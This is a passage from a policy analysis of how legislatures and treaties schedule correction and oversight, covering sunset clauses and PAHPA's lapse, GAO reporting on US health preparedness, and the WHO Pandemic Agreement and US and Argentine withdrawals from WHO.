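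On November 24, 2026, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican and physician, introduced a full renewal bill. According to Trahan's *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2026), the bill would support hospitals and health departments, strengthen the stockpile and reinforce congressional oversight. Its title keeps the initials PAHPA but drops the word "pandemic". The sponsors left themselves little time, because the seven provisions would expire in five weeks and any unfinished bill would die when that Congress ended in early January.

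The lapse did less damage than the word suggests. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Reauthorizing the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act (PAHPA)* argues that last-minute extensions deny agencies and companies the stability they need. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured the harm. The clearer failure is that the expiry date no longer prompted a review. Congress kept extending the old text, so the Act contains few lessons from COVID-19 beyond those Congress added in December 2022.

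### The case for expiry dates after a crisis

The legal scholar Roberta Romano makes the strongest case for sunset clauses in crisis legislation. Romano, in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, describes how major US financial laws come about:

1. Congress acts in a crisis, when it knows little about what went wrong.
2. It adopts proposals that were already available, which often fit the new problem badly.
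3. The law contains mistakes, partly because financial markets keep changing.
4. The US system of checks and balances makes those mistakes hard to undo.

A bill drafted in advance can address the wrong problem. Romano's example is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at several large companies. One section required outside auditors to vouch for a company's internal financial controls. Congress had copied it from the 1991 law on failing banks without analysing whether it suited public companies of every size. Congress did not exempt the smallest companies until it passed another statute eight years later.

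Romano proposes that crisis laws expire after five or six years unless Congress renews them. Each law would state in advance how to judge its success. A panel of outside experts, with its own budget and access to information, would recommend keeping, changing or repealing the law. If the congressional committees did nothing, the recommendation would still go to a floor vote.

*Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) gives three more general reasons for passing temporary laws when a danger is new. Legislators know more by the time they vote on renewal. Exaggerated fears have had time to fade. Lobbyists have more reason to be honest, because they will need to persuade the same legislature again. A temporary law isn't necessarily more work than a permanent one, since its opponents have little reason to fight for repeal when it is about to expire.

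However, Gersen's simplest model also shows why beneficiaries would value such a law less. Suppose that it gives them a benefit *v* every year, and that they value each year's benefit at a fraction *δ* of the year before. If nobody ever repeals a permanent law, it is worth:

v + δv + δ²v + … = v ÷ (1 − δ)

With *δ* at 0.95, that comes to 20*v*. A five-year law with no chance of renewal is worth only about 4.5*v*. A chance of renewal narrows the gap, but a company still has less reason to invest in complying with a temporary law or to defend it later.

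Romano thinks the uncertainty created by expiry dates matters little in finance. Congress had to periodically renew the agency that regulates futures and other derivatives, and the industry still kept inventing new products. But she makes an exception for projects with long lead times, such as drug research. That exception covers much of pandemic preparedness, because a company may need a decade to develop a vaccine. Her argument works better for AI, where developers replace their models within months.

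#### Objections

John Coffee, another law professor, objected that the financial industry would dominate any later review, once the public had stopped paying attention. He also thought regulators already corrected the worst mistakes as they put a law into practice. Romano sets out and answers both objections.

Romano replies that public hearings are harder to capture than an agency's rulemaking, and that unions, pension funds and trial lawyers also lobby on financial law. This is less reassuring for disaster prevention, which has few organized supporters. On the second point, she notes that Congress itself had to exempt small companies from the audit rule. But regulators had repeatedly postponed the rule for those companies, which gives Coffee's argument some support too.

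In *Lasting Legislation*, Kysar (2011) argues that sunset clauses lack the benefits claimed for them and harm the political process. Kysar doubts that they tend to give legislators better information or more flexibility. The history of PAHPA since 2023 fits this criticism, but its first two renewals do not.

The record in the states is also mixed. In the late 1970s, 35 legislatures passed laws requiring periodic reviews of state agencies, but enthusiasm soon faded. Gersen reports high administrative costs and uncertain benefits. Romano reads the studies more favourably, because the reviews led states to close some minor agencies and improve others. She adds that part-time legislators often lacked the time to review agencies properly, so she wants an expert panel.

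A sunset clause might still be worth accepting if it won votes. Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, tested this on 1,639 American adults. Each person read about a law, written to sound liberal, conservative or neutral, on either drug overdoses or the health of Medicaid patients. The law had no expiry date, a fixed one, or one that depended on an evaluation.

In an autumn 2019 survey of the public, expiry dates did not raise support for laws overall. They made liberals more willing to accept conservative laws, but did not make conservatives more willing to accept liberal ones. Republicans held the White House at the time, and legislators may not respond as the public does. Still, a sponsor would be wise to offer an expiry date only in exchange for particular votes.

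### The PATRIOT Act's renewals

The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 had expiry dates on some of its surveillance powers, unlike Sarbanes-Oxley a year later. Romano suggests this was because the act wasn't named after any legislator, so no one had a personal legacy to protect, and because members of both parties were uneasy about the new powers.

- 2005 and 2006: Sixteen provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress extended them briefly, then made fourteen permanent in March 2006. It set a new date for the other two, which covered roving wiretaps and access to business records.
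- 2010 and 2011: Congress extended those two powers several times, without significant changes.
- June 2015: The powers lapsed for about a day. Congress restored them but stopped the government from using them to collect Americans' phone records in bulk.
- March 2020: The House and Senate could not settle their differences over another renewal, and the powers expired.

Most of the temporary provisions therefore went through only one real review. The later renewals are a good test of Gersen's claim that legislators know more the second time. Until Edward Snowden's leaks in June 2013, the public did not know, and many members of Congress did not fully understand, that the government was using the business-records power to collect phone records on a huge scale. The 2015 deadline then gave critics leverage they would not have had against a permanent law.

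The expiry date helped to correct a mistake, but only after a leak had supplied the information. Drafters should not rely on leaks, so the law could require officials to publish, at least a year before the renewal vote, how often they use each power and how they interpret it.

### A rule with no expiry date

In December 2001 a man tried to blow up an airliner with explosives hidden in his shoes. From 2006 the Transportation Security Administration made almost all passengers at US airports take their shoes off for screening. It began to exempt young children, older people and vetted travellers in 2011 and 2012, which suggests it considered other checks adequate for millions of people. It kept the general rule until July 2025.

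The original threat was real, and better scanners may explain part of the delay. But for more than a decade after the first exemptions, the agency did not have to show that everyone else still needed to take off their shoes.

A sunset clause in a statute would not have ended the rule, because the rule came from the agency. Romano suggests a variant that might have ended it, in which regulations made under a crisis law would expire after five years unless the agency, using analysis by independent experts, found them worth their cost. Congress would then vote on the agency's decision.

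### Four ways to schedule a correction

| Design | If legislators do nothing | Main weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sunset | The whole law ends | A useful law can lapse by neglect | Exceptional powers over people or companies |
| Staggered sunset | Different parts end on different dates | There are more deadlines to miss | Large laws with parts that work separately |
| Compulsory review | The law continues | Legislators may ignore the findings | Agencies, grants, stockpiles and reporting duties |
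| Delegated adjustment | Officials can still change the numbers | Officials may weaken the rule or never update it | Thresholds, fees and technical lists |

#### Full sunset

An expiry date suits powers that would be safer to lose than to keep without a new vote, such as the power to close businesses or secretly collect personal records. It can also limit how long a provision takes authority away from others, as in a draft federal AI bill that would preempt state laws for three years.

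Full sunsets work best when a lapse would hurt somebody influential. The FDA's power to charge drug companies for reviewing their products expires every five years, next in October 2027, and Congress has kept renewing it since 1992. Without the fees, the agency would have fewer reviewers and the companies would wait longer for decisions. By contrast, an advisory committee on older people in disasters has no comparable supporters.

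Even a reform with broad support may lapse if its renewal depends on a bill that is stuck for other reasons. During COVID-19, Congress let Medicare pay for many more remote medical appointments, and repeatedly extended the change. The rules still lapsed in the government shutdown of autumn 2025. The National Law Review reported that Congress restored them that November, retroactive to October 1. According to the law firm Hobbs Straus, Congress later extended them to the end of 2027.

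Frequent renewals make a law more likely to lapse. If each renewal has an independent 95 percent chance of success, a law that needs four in twenty years has an 81 percent chance of surviving them all (0.95⁴). With twenty yearly renewals, the chance falls to 36 percent (0.95²⁰). Real renewals are not independent, but the comparison is a good reason to avoid one-year terms for laws that should last.

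People who rely on a measure also need time to adjust when it ends. In June 2026 the health secretary announced that emergency authorizations for COVID-19 drugs and biological products would end in June 2027. A sunset clause can include a similar notice period.

#### Staggered sunset

In 1979, Senator Edward Kennedy proposed staggered reviews, in which the president and Congress would examine a different group of related agencies each year. If congressional committees failed to act on the president's recommendations within a year, each chamber would have had to vote on them. Congress never adopted such a system.

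Staggered dates might have kept the dispute over drug shortages from delaying all of PAHPA. They would also let specialists concentrate on one subject at a time. However, it can be hard to get floor time for a small renewal, so minor provisions might lapse more often. Expiry dates in spring, away from the September 30 budget deadline, would make a government shutdown less likely to suspend emergency powers.

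#### Delegated adjustment

A legislature can keep a duty in statute while letting an agency change the numerical threshold attached to it, as the EU does with its compute threshold. This is often part of planned adaptive regulation, in which the law specifies from the start what evidence officials will collect and when they will use it to revise the rule.

US securities regulators tried something close to this in 2004, when they ran a randomized experiment that relaxed limits on short selling (betting that a share price will fall). The results led them to repeal one of the limits in 2007. After the financial crisis, opponents of the repeal pressed for the limit's return, and in 2010 the regulators brought back a narrower version. Good evidence helped them revise the rule, but it wasn't enough to keep the revision fully in place after a crisis.

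Romano would also let agencies exempt some companies from a rule and compare the results. If companies have to ask for exemptions, those that find the rule most costly will apply, which makes the comparison unreliable. Choosing by lot solves that problem but gives the winners an advantage over their competitors. It would also be hard to defend exempting randomly chosen laboratories from a biosafety rule. A safer option is to make everyone comply with a new rule eventually, but draw lots to decide who has to start first.

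### A model clause for compulsory review

Before he joined the Supreme Court, Stephen Breyer proposed reviewing regulatory programmes regularly and letting them continue if Congress did not act. Romano explains that he rejected sunset clauses because a minority in Congress could block renewal and so end a programme that most members supported. Romano would keep the sunset but exempt the renewal vote from the filibuster. Breyer's version is safer for a preparedness law, because a crowded calendar can prevent renewal as easily as a filibuster can.

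The following clause combines Breyer's default with Romano's panel, criteria and timetable:

> (a) This Act remains in force until Congress amends or repeals it.
>
> (b) Within four years of enactment, and every five years after that, an independent panel shall publish a review of this Act. The panel shall recommend whether to keep, amend or repeal each section, and shall submit a bill to carry out any changes.
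>
> (c) The panel shall consider whether each section has reduced the danger it addresses, what it has cost, and whether new evidence has changed the understanding of that danger.
>
> (d) Agencies shall give the panel the records it requests, including records of how they have used each power.
>
> (e) If the responsible committees have not reported the bill within 120 days, each chamber shall vote on it within the next 30 sitting days, without a filibuster.
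>
> (f) If the panel misses its deadline, the Comptroller General shall complete the review within 180 days.

The Comptroller General heads the Government Accountability Office, and a president cannot easily obstruct that office by leaving seats on the panel empty. The statute would also need to specify who appoints the panel and set aside money for each review. Four years is reasonable for a pandemic law, but an AI law should probably have its first review after two.

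Paragraph (e) is the weakest part because a later Congress can set aside its own procedures, as the House did with the Medicare funding warning in 2008. If that happened here, the country would lose a review but keep the law. A bad section would also stay in force, so any exceptional power in the same statute should have its own expiry date. If PAHPA had contained a review clause like this one, its emergency hiring power would have stayed in force while Congress argued about drug shortages.

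## Using required reports to detect decline

A review every five years would be too slow to catch a stockpile that runs down in two. During the 2009 H1N1 flu pandemic, the US government sent out about 85 million N95 masks from its national stockpile, and it had replaced few of them by the time COVID-19 arrived. The law authorizing the stockpile stayed in force throughout. A yearly count of the stockpile, sent to people who could buy more, might have exposed the shortage in time. US law already requires several reports of this kind, but their record is poor.

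### Routine inspections and outside alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) describes two ways for legislators to learn that a programme is failing, which it calls police patrols and fire alarms. On a patrol, Congress inspects a sample of what agencies do, through audits, hearings and required reports. With fire alarms, Congress gives outsiders the means to complain, such as access to records or a right to sue, and waits to hear from them. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that members of Congress have good reason to prefer alarms, because patrols use up time on agencies that are doing nothing wrong, while alarms leave most of the searching to the people affected.

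Relying on complaints works when a failure hurts someone straight away. If pensions arrive late, millions of people complain. But nobody complains about an expired antidote until there is a chemical attack, so preparedness depends more on regular checks than most government work does. AI incident reporting duties combine the two approaches, because a developer has to report its own incidents. Publishing the results of regular checks can also help a hospital or local newspaper notice a nearby shortage that Congress has overlooked.

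Kamarck thinks Congress does too little routine oversight. LegBranch's *Does Congress Need a Congressional Oversight Office?* summarizes her proposal for a permanent office that would gather warning signs every year in time for the budget. Such an office might help, but Congress has had plenty of warnings about health preparedness.

### Warnings from the Government Accountability Office

*Air Travel and Communicable Diseases* (2015), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found more than four years before COVID-19 that the United States had no national plan for dealing with infectious air passengers, although an aviation treaty required one. All 14 airports and three airlines that GAO reviewed had their own plans. The transport department agreed that a national plan was needed but thought health agencies should lead the work. In June 2020, during the pandemic,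 GAO told Congress that the department had still not acted on the 2015 recommendation.

The department agreed to take charge in 2022, and in December of that year Congress gave it a legal deadline of December 29, 2024. In April 2025 the plan was still under review at the White House budget office and had no completion date.

In January 2022 GAO added the health department's leadership of public health emergencies to its high-risk list, which covers government operations that are especially vulnerable to waste or need major change. GAO's *COVID-19* (2022) described more than a decade of persistent problems, including unclear roles and incomplete data. GAO had made 115 recommendations on the subject since fiscal year 2007, and 72 were still open. But 49 of those 72 concerned COVID-19 (Jercich, *Congressional watchdog calls HHS approach to public health emergencies 'high risk'*), so at most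 23 could have been unheeded warnings from before the pandemic.

One of the serious older failures involved a network for tracking health threats in near real time. Federal law has required the network since 2006, but GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) reported that the Department of Health and Human Services still had not built it.

GAO first rated the department's progress in February 2025. The table summarizes the ratings in GAO's *High-Risk Series* (2025).

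| Criterion | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership commitment | Partly met | The department had named two lead offices and finished an emergency plan, but needed better coordination |
| Capacity | Partly met | Agencies had begun workforce planning, but the emergency medical teams were still short of recruits |
| Action plan | Not met | The department had not set out the root causes of its problems and how it would fix them |
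| Monitoring | Not met | Without an action plan, it had no milestones against which to measure progress |
| Demonstrated progress | Not met | During COVID-19 and mpox, states were unsure whom to ask for medicines and supplies |

A place on the list carries no immediate penalty (Associated Press, 2022), and the department has been slow to respond. In June 2026, GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) counted 436 open recommendations across all the department's work, 38 of them priorities. The department had carried out four priority recommendations in the previous year, the same number GAO (2025) reported a year earlier. At that rate, it would need more than nine years to carry out the 38 priority recommendations, even if GAO added no more.

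The department's record over a longer period is better. It had implemented about 70 percent of the recommendations GAO made five years earlier, compared with 77 percent across the government. GAO's reports lead to changes, but often too slowly for a problem that could become urgent in any winter. The next update of the high-risk list is due in early 2027.

### The medical countermeasure budget

The health department's preparedness agency, ASPR, must send Congress a five-year budget for medical countermeasures by March 15 each year and publish it. In it, the agencies involved estimate what they need for research, purchases and stockpiling, without regard to competing priorities. The latest edition, ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026), covers 2025 to 2029. The table gives its totals in billions of dollars.

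| Agency | Stated need | If funding stays flat | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA | 37.1 | 9.3 | 27.9 |
| National stockpile | 8.2 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| National Institutes of Health | 17.1 | 16.8 | 0.3 |
| CDC | 3.2 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| FDA | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Total | 66.9 | 33.4 | 33.5 |

"Flat" here refers to the level the president proposed for 2026, not the money Congress voted. Using the proposal makes almost no difference to the total, because the president requested about $6.7 billion, the same amount Congress had voted for 2025. It makes more difference for individual programmes. For example, the president proposed $750 million for the stockpile in 2026, and Congress provided about $1 billion.

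The gap was $46.4 billion in the previous edition, ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2024). It shrank mainly because the agencies lowered their estimate of the need by $12.6 billion, while yearly funding stayed close to its 2023 level of $6.6 billion. The new edition puts the decrease at $4 billion, which doesn't match the published totals. Someone who tracked only the gap could wrongly conclude that Congress had substantially increased funding.

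Legislators also have reason to discount the estimates, because the agencies that make them would receive the money. BARDA's stated need jumps from $1.8 billion in 2026 to $13.7 billion in 2027, an increase that Congress was very unlikely to approve. In CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*, the supply specialist Prashant Yadav complained that the budget lacks a cohesive action plan. The estimates would be more useful if the agencies also ranked their needs and explained what the next $1 billion would buy.

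ASPR published no edition in 2025 and released the next one on July 15, 2026, four months after the deadline. By then a House committee had approved its health spending bill for 2027. ASPR (2026) explains that the administration wants to align the report with the president's budget. Aligning them would let legislators compare the stated need with the president's request. But presidents often submit their budgets late, so the law should keep a fixed final deadline for the report.

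### Too many reports

Federal agencies prepare thousands of reports for Congress every year, and many probably go unread. One, mentioned by Government Executive (1998), covered the size and condition of California's tule elk herd. The *Federal Reports Elimination and Sunset Act of 1995* abolished some reporting duties at once and ended many others automatically after four years. The president then listed more than 400 reports as unnecessary or wasteful. A second law, in 1998, ended 120 and modified 11, according to *Unnecessary or Wasteful Reports to Congress*, a chapter of the president's budget for 2000.

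The automatic cut-off also ended the legal requirements for reports that people used. BudgetCounsel's *Title 31, U.S. Code (Selected)* notes that Congress later passed several laws to exempt such reports. In 2004, one of those laws, which CustomsMobile reproduces, restored the requirement for the Social Security trustees' yearly report. The trustees had kept publishing it, but a less prominent report might have disappeared.

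Health preparedness has too many overlapping reports. Besides the countermeasure budget, the U.S. Code requires a stockpile review by March 15 each year, and a third yearly report covers preparedness in general. All three go to the same four committees. If Congress merged them into one short report that tracked the same measures every year, the report would be easier to read and a missed one would be easier to notice.

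### Plans and tested ability

In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first among 195 countries, with 83.5 points out of 100. The Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security produced the index with the Economist Intelligence Unit. By early January 2022 the United States had reported more than 830,000 COVID-19 deaths, and its death rate was among the highest of any rich country.

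The researchers had worked from public documents, so a country could earn points for laws and plans without showing that it could use them under pressure. The overall score also hid particular weaknesses, such as the United States' ranking near the bottom for access to health care.

The index had some value. Its creators warned that no country was fully prepared. In 2023 Ledesma and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the index, found that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths, after adjusting for age and under-reporting. But a pattern across many countries is little help to a legislature assessing its own, and the American score was badly misleading.

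An exercise that same year was a much better guide. From January to August 2019, the health department ran Crimson Contagion, a simulation of a flu pandemic that began in China. Participants were confused about which agency was in charge and found that the country could not quickly produce enough protective equipment and medicines. Officials marked the draft report, dated October 2019, as not for disclosure. The public learned of it from the New York Times in March 2020.

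The department has since moved further toward counting completed tasks. In 2024 it gave states and other jurisdictions almost $900 million through two programmes, one for public health departments and one for hospitals. Over five years, recipients must complete 34 activities for the first and 29 for the second, such as writing plans and holding exercises. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2026) found that officials check whether recipients finish these activities but don't collect information on whether they have the 19 abilities in the department's guidance, which include treating mass casualties and large-scale testing for new pathogens.

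Under the previous rules, recipients had to assess these abilities every year. The department dropped the annual assessment to reduce paperwork. CDC officials also told GAO that abilities are hard to measure in a standard way because places face different threats. Both objections are reasonable, but FEMA still collects similar information every year. Recipients also have to submit reports after exercises and real emergencies, which could supply much of the evidence without another form. These reports would be more reliable than self-assessments, because states have a reason to rate themselves generously.

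### Removing the people who report

Most large federal departments have an inspector general, who investigates waste and misconduct and reports to both Congress and the department's head. In April 2020 Christi Grimm, who led the inspector general's office at the health department, reported that hospitals were severely short of COVID-19 tests and protective equipment. President Trump attacked the report and soon nominated someone else to lead the office, but the Senate never confirmed the nominee.

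Grimm became the permanent inspector general under President Biden. Trump dismissed her in January 2025, along with more than a dozen other inspectors general. That September a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law by failing to give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons. The judge did not reinstate them, because Trump could give notice and dismiss them again. After Trump v. Slaughter, a notice requirement may be the most protection Congress can count on for these posts.

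A government can also stop a board from reporting by leaving its seats empty. In January 2025 Trump dismissed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism powers such as those in the PATRIOT Act. That left one member, too few to issue the board's formal reports.

In October 2026, ASPR (2026) advertised for members of two 13-seat boards, one on biodefence and one on children in disasters, but did not say how many seats were vacant. The PAHPA provision for the children's committee is among those that expire on December 31, less than six weeks after applications closed. A statute could let existing members stay until the government replaces them, though it would not stop a president from dismissing them.

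### What gives a report force

Someone outside the agency should write the report. GAO is a good choice because the president can't dismiss its head, although an acting head was in charge in June 2026. The law should also set a fixed publication date, early enough for the committees that write spending bills to use the report.

The report should use a few indicators and keep their definitions the same from year to year. The table suggests some for health preparedness.

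| Easy to report | Better indicator | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| States with a vaccination plan | Doses given per hour | A live exercise at sites that examiners choose shortly beforehand |
| Money spent on the stockpile | Share of the required doses that are in date | Auditors count samples in the warehouses |
| People enrolled in emergency medical teams | Share who report for duty within 48 hours | An unannounced call-up |
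| Grants paid to laboratories | Days needed to test 10,000 samples | Examiners send dummy samples |

Live exercises are expensive, so examiners could test only a few states each year, chosen at random. They could keep the scenario secret so that officials can't rehearse for it. Detailed stockpile figures might help an attacker, so GAO could publish national totals and give committees the details in private.

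Federal agencies already have 180 days to tell Congress how they will respond to a GAO recommendation. When GAO published *Public Health Preparedness* (2026), it was awaiting the response about the preparedness grants and expected it in the summer. But a response can be little more than polite agreement, as happened with the transport department's aviation plan. The law should require each response to name a responsible official, a completion date and a cost, or give reasons for refusing.

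Failing to report or respond must also have consequences. The Medicare funding warning had little effect because presidents could ignore it without penalty. GAO points out that Congress can hold hearings or withhold money, but withholding preparedness funds because of a late report would hurt the people the programme protects. Withholding part of the budget for the department's leadership would be better. Congress did something similar in December 2025, when it withheld a quarter of the defence secretary's travel budget until the Pentagon handed over video and orders for its strikes on suspected drug boats. If an agency fails to supply a figure, GAO could publish its own estimate and mark the ability as untested, so that missing data would count against the agency.

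## Making international commitments survive withdrawal

A national law cannot make another country report an outbreak. Governments have to rely on promises to each other, which no world government can enforce. After COVID-19, they made several such promises, mostly through the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency. The United States, WHO's largest funder, then announced that it was leaving the organization.

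### Four ways out

| Way out | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal with notice | A member announces that it will leave and waits for a set period | The US gave WHO a year's notice in January 2025 |
| Rejecting an amendment | A member stays under the old rules and refuses the new ones | The US rejected new health regulations in July 2025 |
| Non-ratification | A government negotiates or signs a treaty but never gives the final approval that would bind it | The US signed the Kyoto Protocol on climate change in 1998 and never ratified it |
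| Non-payment | A member stops paying its dues | The US paid WHO nothing for 2024 and 2025 |

The first two require governments to act, but the last two require only inaction, so they are the international equivalents of letting a law lapse or underfunding it.

### A pandemic treaty that nobody can sign yet

The World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's members, adopted the Pandemic Agreement on May 20, 2025, after three years of negotiation. CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO* reported that a committee had approved it the day before by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. The treaty covers prevention, preparedness and fairer access to medical products. It takes effect 30 days after the sixtieth ratification.

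The WHO Pandemic Agreement had no ratifications by December 2026. Under the text published by WHO (2025), states can't sign it until the World Health Assembly adopts an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, the companies that used them would share some of the resulting vaccines, drugs and tests.

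Negotiators did not finish the annex in time for the May 2026 Assembly, which extended the talks for up to a year (Free Malaysia Today, *WHO states strike deal to extend talks on pandemic treaty*, 2026). The main dispute is about enforcement. Developing countries want anyone who receives a pathogen or its sequence to sign a binding contract at that point. Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan (2026), in *PABS negotiations extended; legal certainty stressed by developing countries*, blame the delay largely on rich countries' reluctance to accept these contracts. They write for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that favours them.

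In September 2026 negotiators were still discussing what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential and which laboratories and databases could take part. Some delegations saw no reason to rush, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). One of the treaty's original architects took the opposite view that month in Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026). After two more weeks of talks in November, Brazil's ambassador told reporters that negotiators had made considerable progress on both access and benefits (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). Governments now aim to submit the annex to the Assembly in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

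Moving the hardest question into an annex let the Assembly adopt the main text while COVID-19 was still fairly recent. But countries can't sign the main text until the annex is settled, so one unresolved dispute delays everything else. Developing countries would probably have resisted opening the main text for signature without the annex, since they would have lost their main leverage over the benefits.

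WHO's tobacco treaty needed only 40 ratifications and took 21 months to come into force. At that pace, even a deal in May 2027 would not bring the Pandemic Agreement into force until early 2029, nine years after COVID-19 began to spread.

### Health regulations that bind by default

The International Health Regulations, which require countries to report dangerous outbreaks, were changed much faster. The Assembly adopted amendments in June 2024, and they came into force on September 19, 2025, less than 16 months later. The amendments define a "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alarm than the regulations had before, and set up a committee and a financing mechanism to help countries comply.

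An amendment to the International Health Regulations binds every state that does not object by a deadline, whereas a new treaty binds only the states that ratify it. The United States and Italy objected to amendments in July 2025, but most countries became bound without having to act.

This procedure protects a commitment well from legislative neglect, but it can't make a government comply, and it gives an opponent an easy way to refuse. It is also more acceptable for updating an existing system than for creating new duties, because some parliaments would object to being bound just because they didn't respond. The Pandemic Agreement uses it sparingly. Once the treaty is in force, its members can decide that a technical or procedural annex will bind every member that doesn't refuse it within six months. Ordinary amendments will bind only the countries that accept them.

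### Leaving an organization with no exit

WHO's constitution has no general withdrawal clause. Steven Solomon, WHO's principal legal officer, says in Michigan Public's *The U.S. says its divorce from WHO is final on Jan. 22* (2026) that the drafters left one out because they thought a universal organization would make the world safer. The United States is an exception because, when it joined in 1948, Congress reserved the right to leave after giving one year's notice and paying what the country owed for the current fiscal year.

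President Trump first gave notice of withdrawal from the WHO in 2020, and President Biden cancelled it on his first day in office, before the one-year notice period ended. Trump gave notice again on the first day of his second term, in January 2025. A year later his administration declared the withdrawal complete, although the United States still owed its dues for 2024 and 2025. Michigan Public puts the debt at $278 million, and Fierce Healthcare's *US to officially exit WHO despite unpaid fees totaling $260M* puts it at $260 million. Lawrence Gostin, a professor of global health law who directs a WHO centre, said that leaving without paying was unlawful but that nobody was doing anything to stop the president.

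WHO refused to treat the American withdrawal as legally binding while the debt remained. In May 2026 the Assembly moved to suspend American voting rights by 2027, though this would have little effect on a government that says it is no longer a member (Sassmannshausen, 2026, *World Health Assembly Declines to Recognize Argentina's Withdrawal From WHO*).

Argentina announced its own departure in March 2026, a year after giving notice. It had never reserved a right to leave, so it relied on general treaty law, which sometimes allows a country to leave a treaty that doesn't mention withdrawal. WHO's director-general advised members to reject this argument. The Assembly noted Argentina's letter and decided to do nothing more for now, so the country's legal status is unresolved. According to Think Global Health (2026), Israel's delegate told WHO's executive board in February that there were strong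 voices in Israel for leaving too.

The vagueness can make it easier for countries to return. When seven Soviet-bloc countries tried to leave in 1949 and 1950, WHO called them inactive members. They came back a few years later without reapplying, and the Assembly let them pay only part of what they owed (Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA's Voting Rights, Retains Iran's*). The United States or Argentina could return the same way under a future government.

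### What the departures cost

The United States had provided about 18 percent of WHO's funding, according to GMA Network. WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. It also expected to lose 2,371 staff by mid-2026, a quarter of the 9,457 it employed at the end of 2024, Health Policy Watch reported. Other donors were also cutting back, so the American exit was not the only cause.

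In late 2025 WHO projected a gap of about $1.05 billion in the smaller budget, though it was negotiating for roughly that amount. At the 2026 Assembly, delegates warned that the staff cuts were weakening WHO's ability to respond to emergencies (Health Policy Watch). By September the director-general had denied that WHO was in crisis and said there would be no new wave of cuts (RIA Novosti, *В ВОЗ заявили, что новой волны сокращений бюджета не будет*, 2026).

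The effect on data sharing is harder to measure. CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) reports that the US government withdrew its staff from WHO and began replacing joint work with direct deals with other countries. Gostin told Fortune (2026) that the government was unlikely to reach agreements with more than a couple of dozen countries. Many new viruses first appear in China, which has little reason to sign such a deal. Gostin also expected the United States to lose access to WHO's influenza network, whose laboratories track new strains and help choose which ones go into each season's vaccine.

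### What kept working

During the notice year, WHO still let American scientists attend the meeting that chooses flu strains for vaccines. WHO wanted their expertise, and the United States needed the strains for its own vaccines. In January 2026, US officials were discussing whether to send scientists to the next meeting. The network has laboratories in many countries, so it could choose strains without American scientists, though probably less well.

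Argentina kept its membership of the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), which serves as WHO's regional office for the Americas. PAHO is older than WHO and has its own budget and governing bodies. It also runs a fund that buys vaccines in bulk for its members, which Argentina has cited as a reason to stay.

This separation has its own problems. In early 2026, passengers on a cruise ship that had left an Argentine port fell ill with hantavirus. Think Global Health reports that it was unclear whether Argentina had to notify PAHO or WHO, and which of them was in charge. PAHO is also vulnerable if countries stop paying. In September, *US Proposal To Eliminate PAHO Funding Raises Alarm Over Health Security* (Samantaroy, 2026) reported that the United States had proposed to end its funding for PAHO.

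The Pandemic Fund has survived too. The G20, a group of large economies, launched it in 2022 to help poorer countries pay for laboratories, disease tracking and health workers. It gives grants before an outbreak, unlike the World Bank's earlier pandemic insurance. The World Bank hosts it, so leaving WHO doesn't remove a country from it. In 2024 the fund asked donors for another $2 billion, and by that October they had pledged almost half, including up to $667 million from the United States, the largest pledge. But an American pledge is only a promise to ask Congress for the money. Congress can refuse, or a later president can drop the request, without the country withdrawing from any agreement.

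### Which designs held up

#### Notice periods

A notice period protects an international commitment only if a new government takes office before the period ends. In 2020 the US gave one year's notice that it would leave WHO, and Biden took office in time to cancel the withdrawal. Trump gave notice again in 2025, and the withdrawal took effect a year later, with three years of his term left.

The Paris Agreement on climate change restricts withdrawal more tightly. A country can't give notice during its first three years as a member, and its withdrawal takes effect a year after it gives notice. The first American withdrawal therefore took effect on November 4, 2020, one day after the election Trump lost, and the US rejoined within months under Biden. By the time Trump returned to office, the three-year restriction had expired, so the second withdrawal took only a year.

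The Pandemic Agreement will bar members from giving notice of withdrawal for their first two years, and will then require one year's notice. No member could leave in less than three years, but after that leaving would be as easy as leaving WHO was for the United States. The notice period would have to last almost four years to guarantee an American presidential election before every exit, and few governments would accept that.

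#### Entry-into-force numbers

The Pandemic Agreement needs ratification by any 60 countries to take effect, so no single government can block it. Requiring particular countries to ratify is risky. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests needs ratification by 44 named states, and because some have refused, it still isn't in force after 30 years.

A simple count has the opposite weakness, since it can bring a treaty into force without the countries that matter most. This is tolerable for disease reporting, because each additional country makes the system more useful to the others, but it would be a serious flaw in an agreement that restricted something only a few countries could do.

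#### Broad funding

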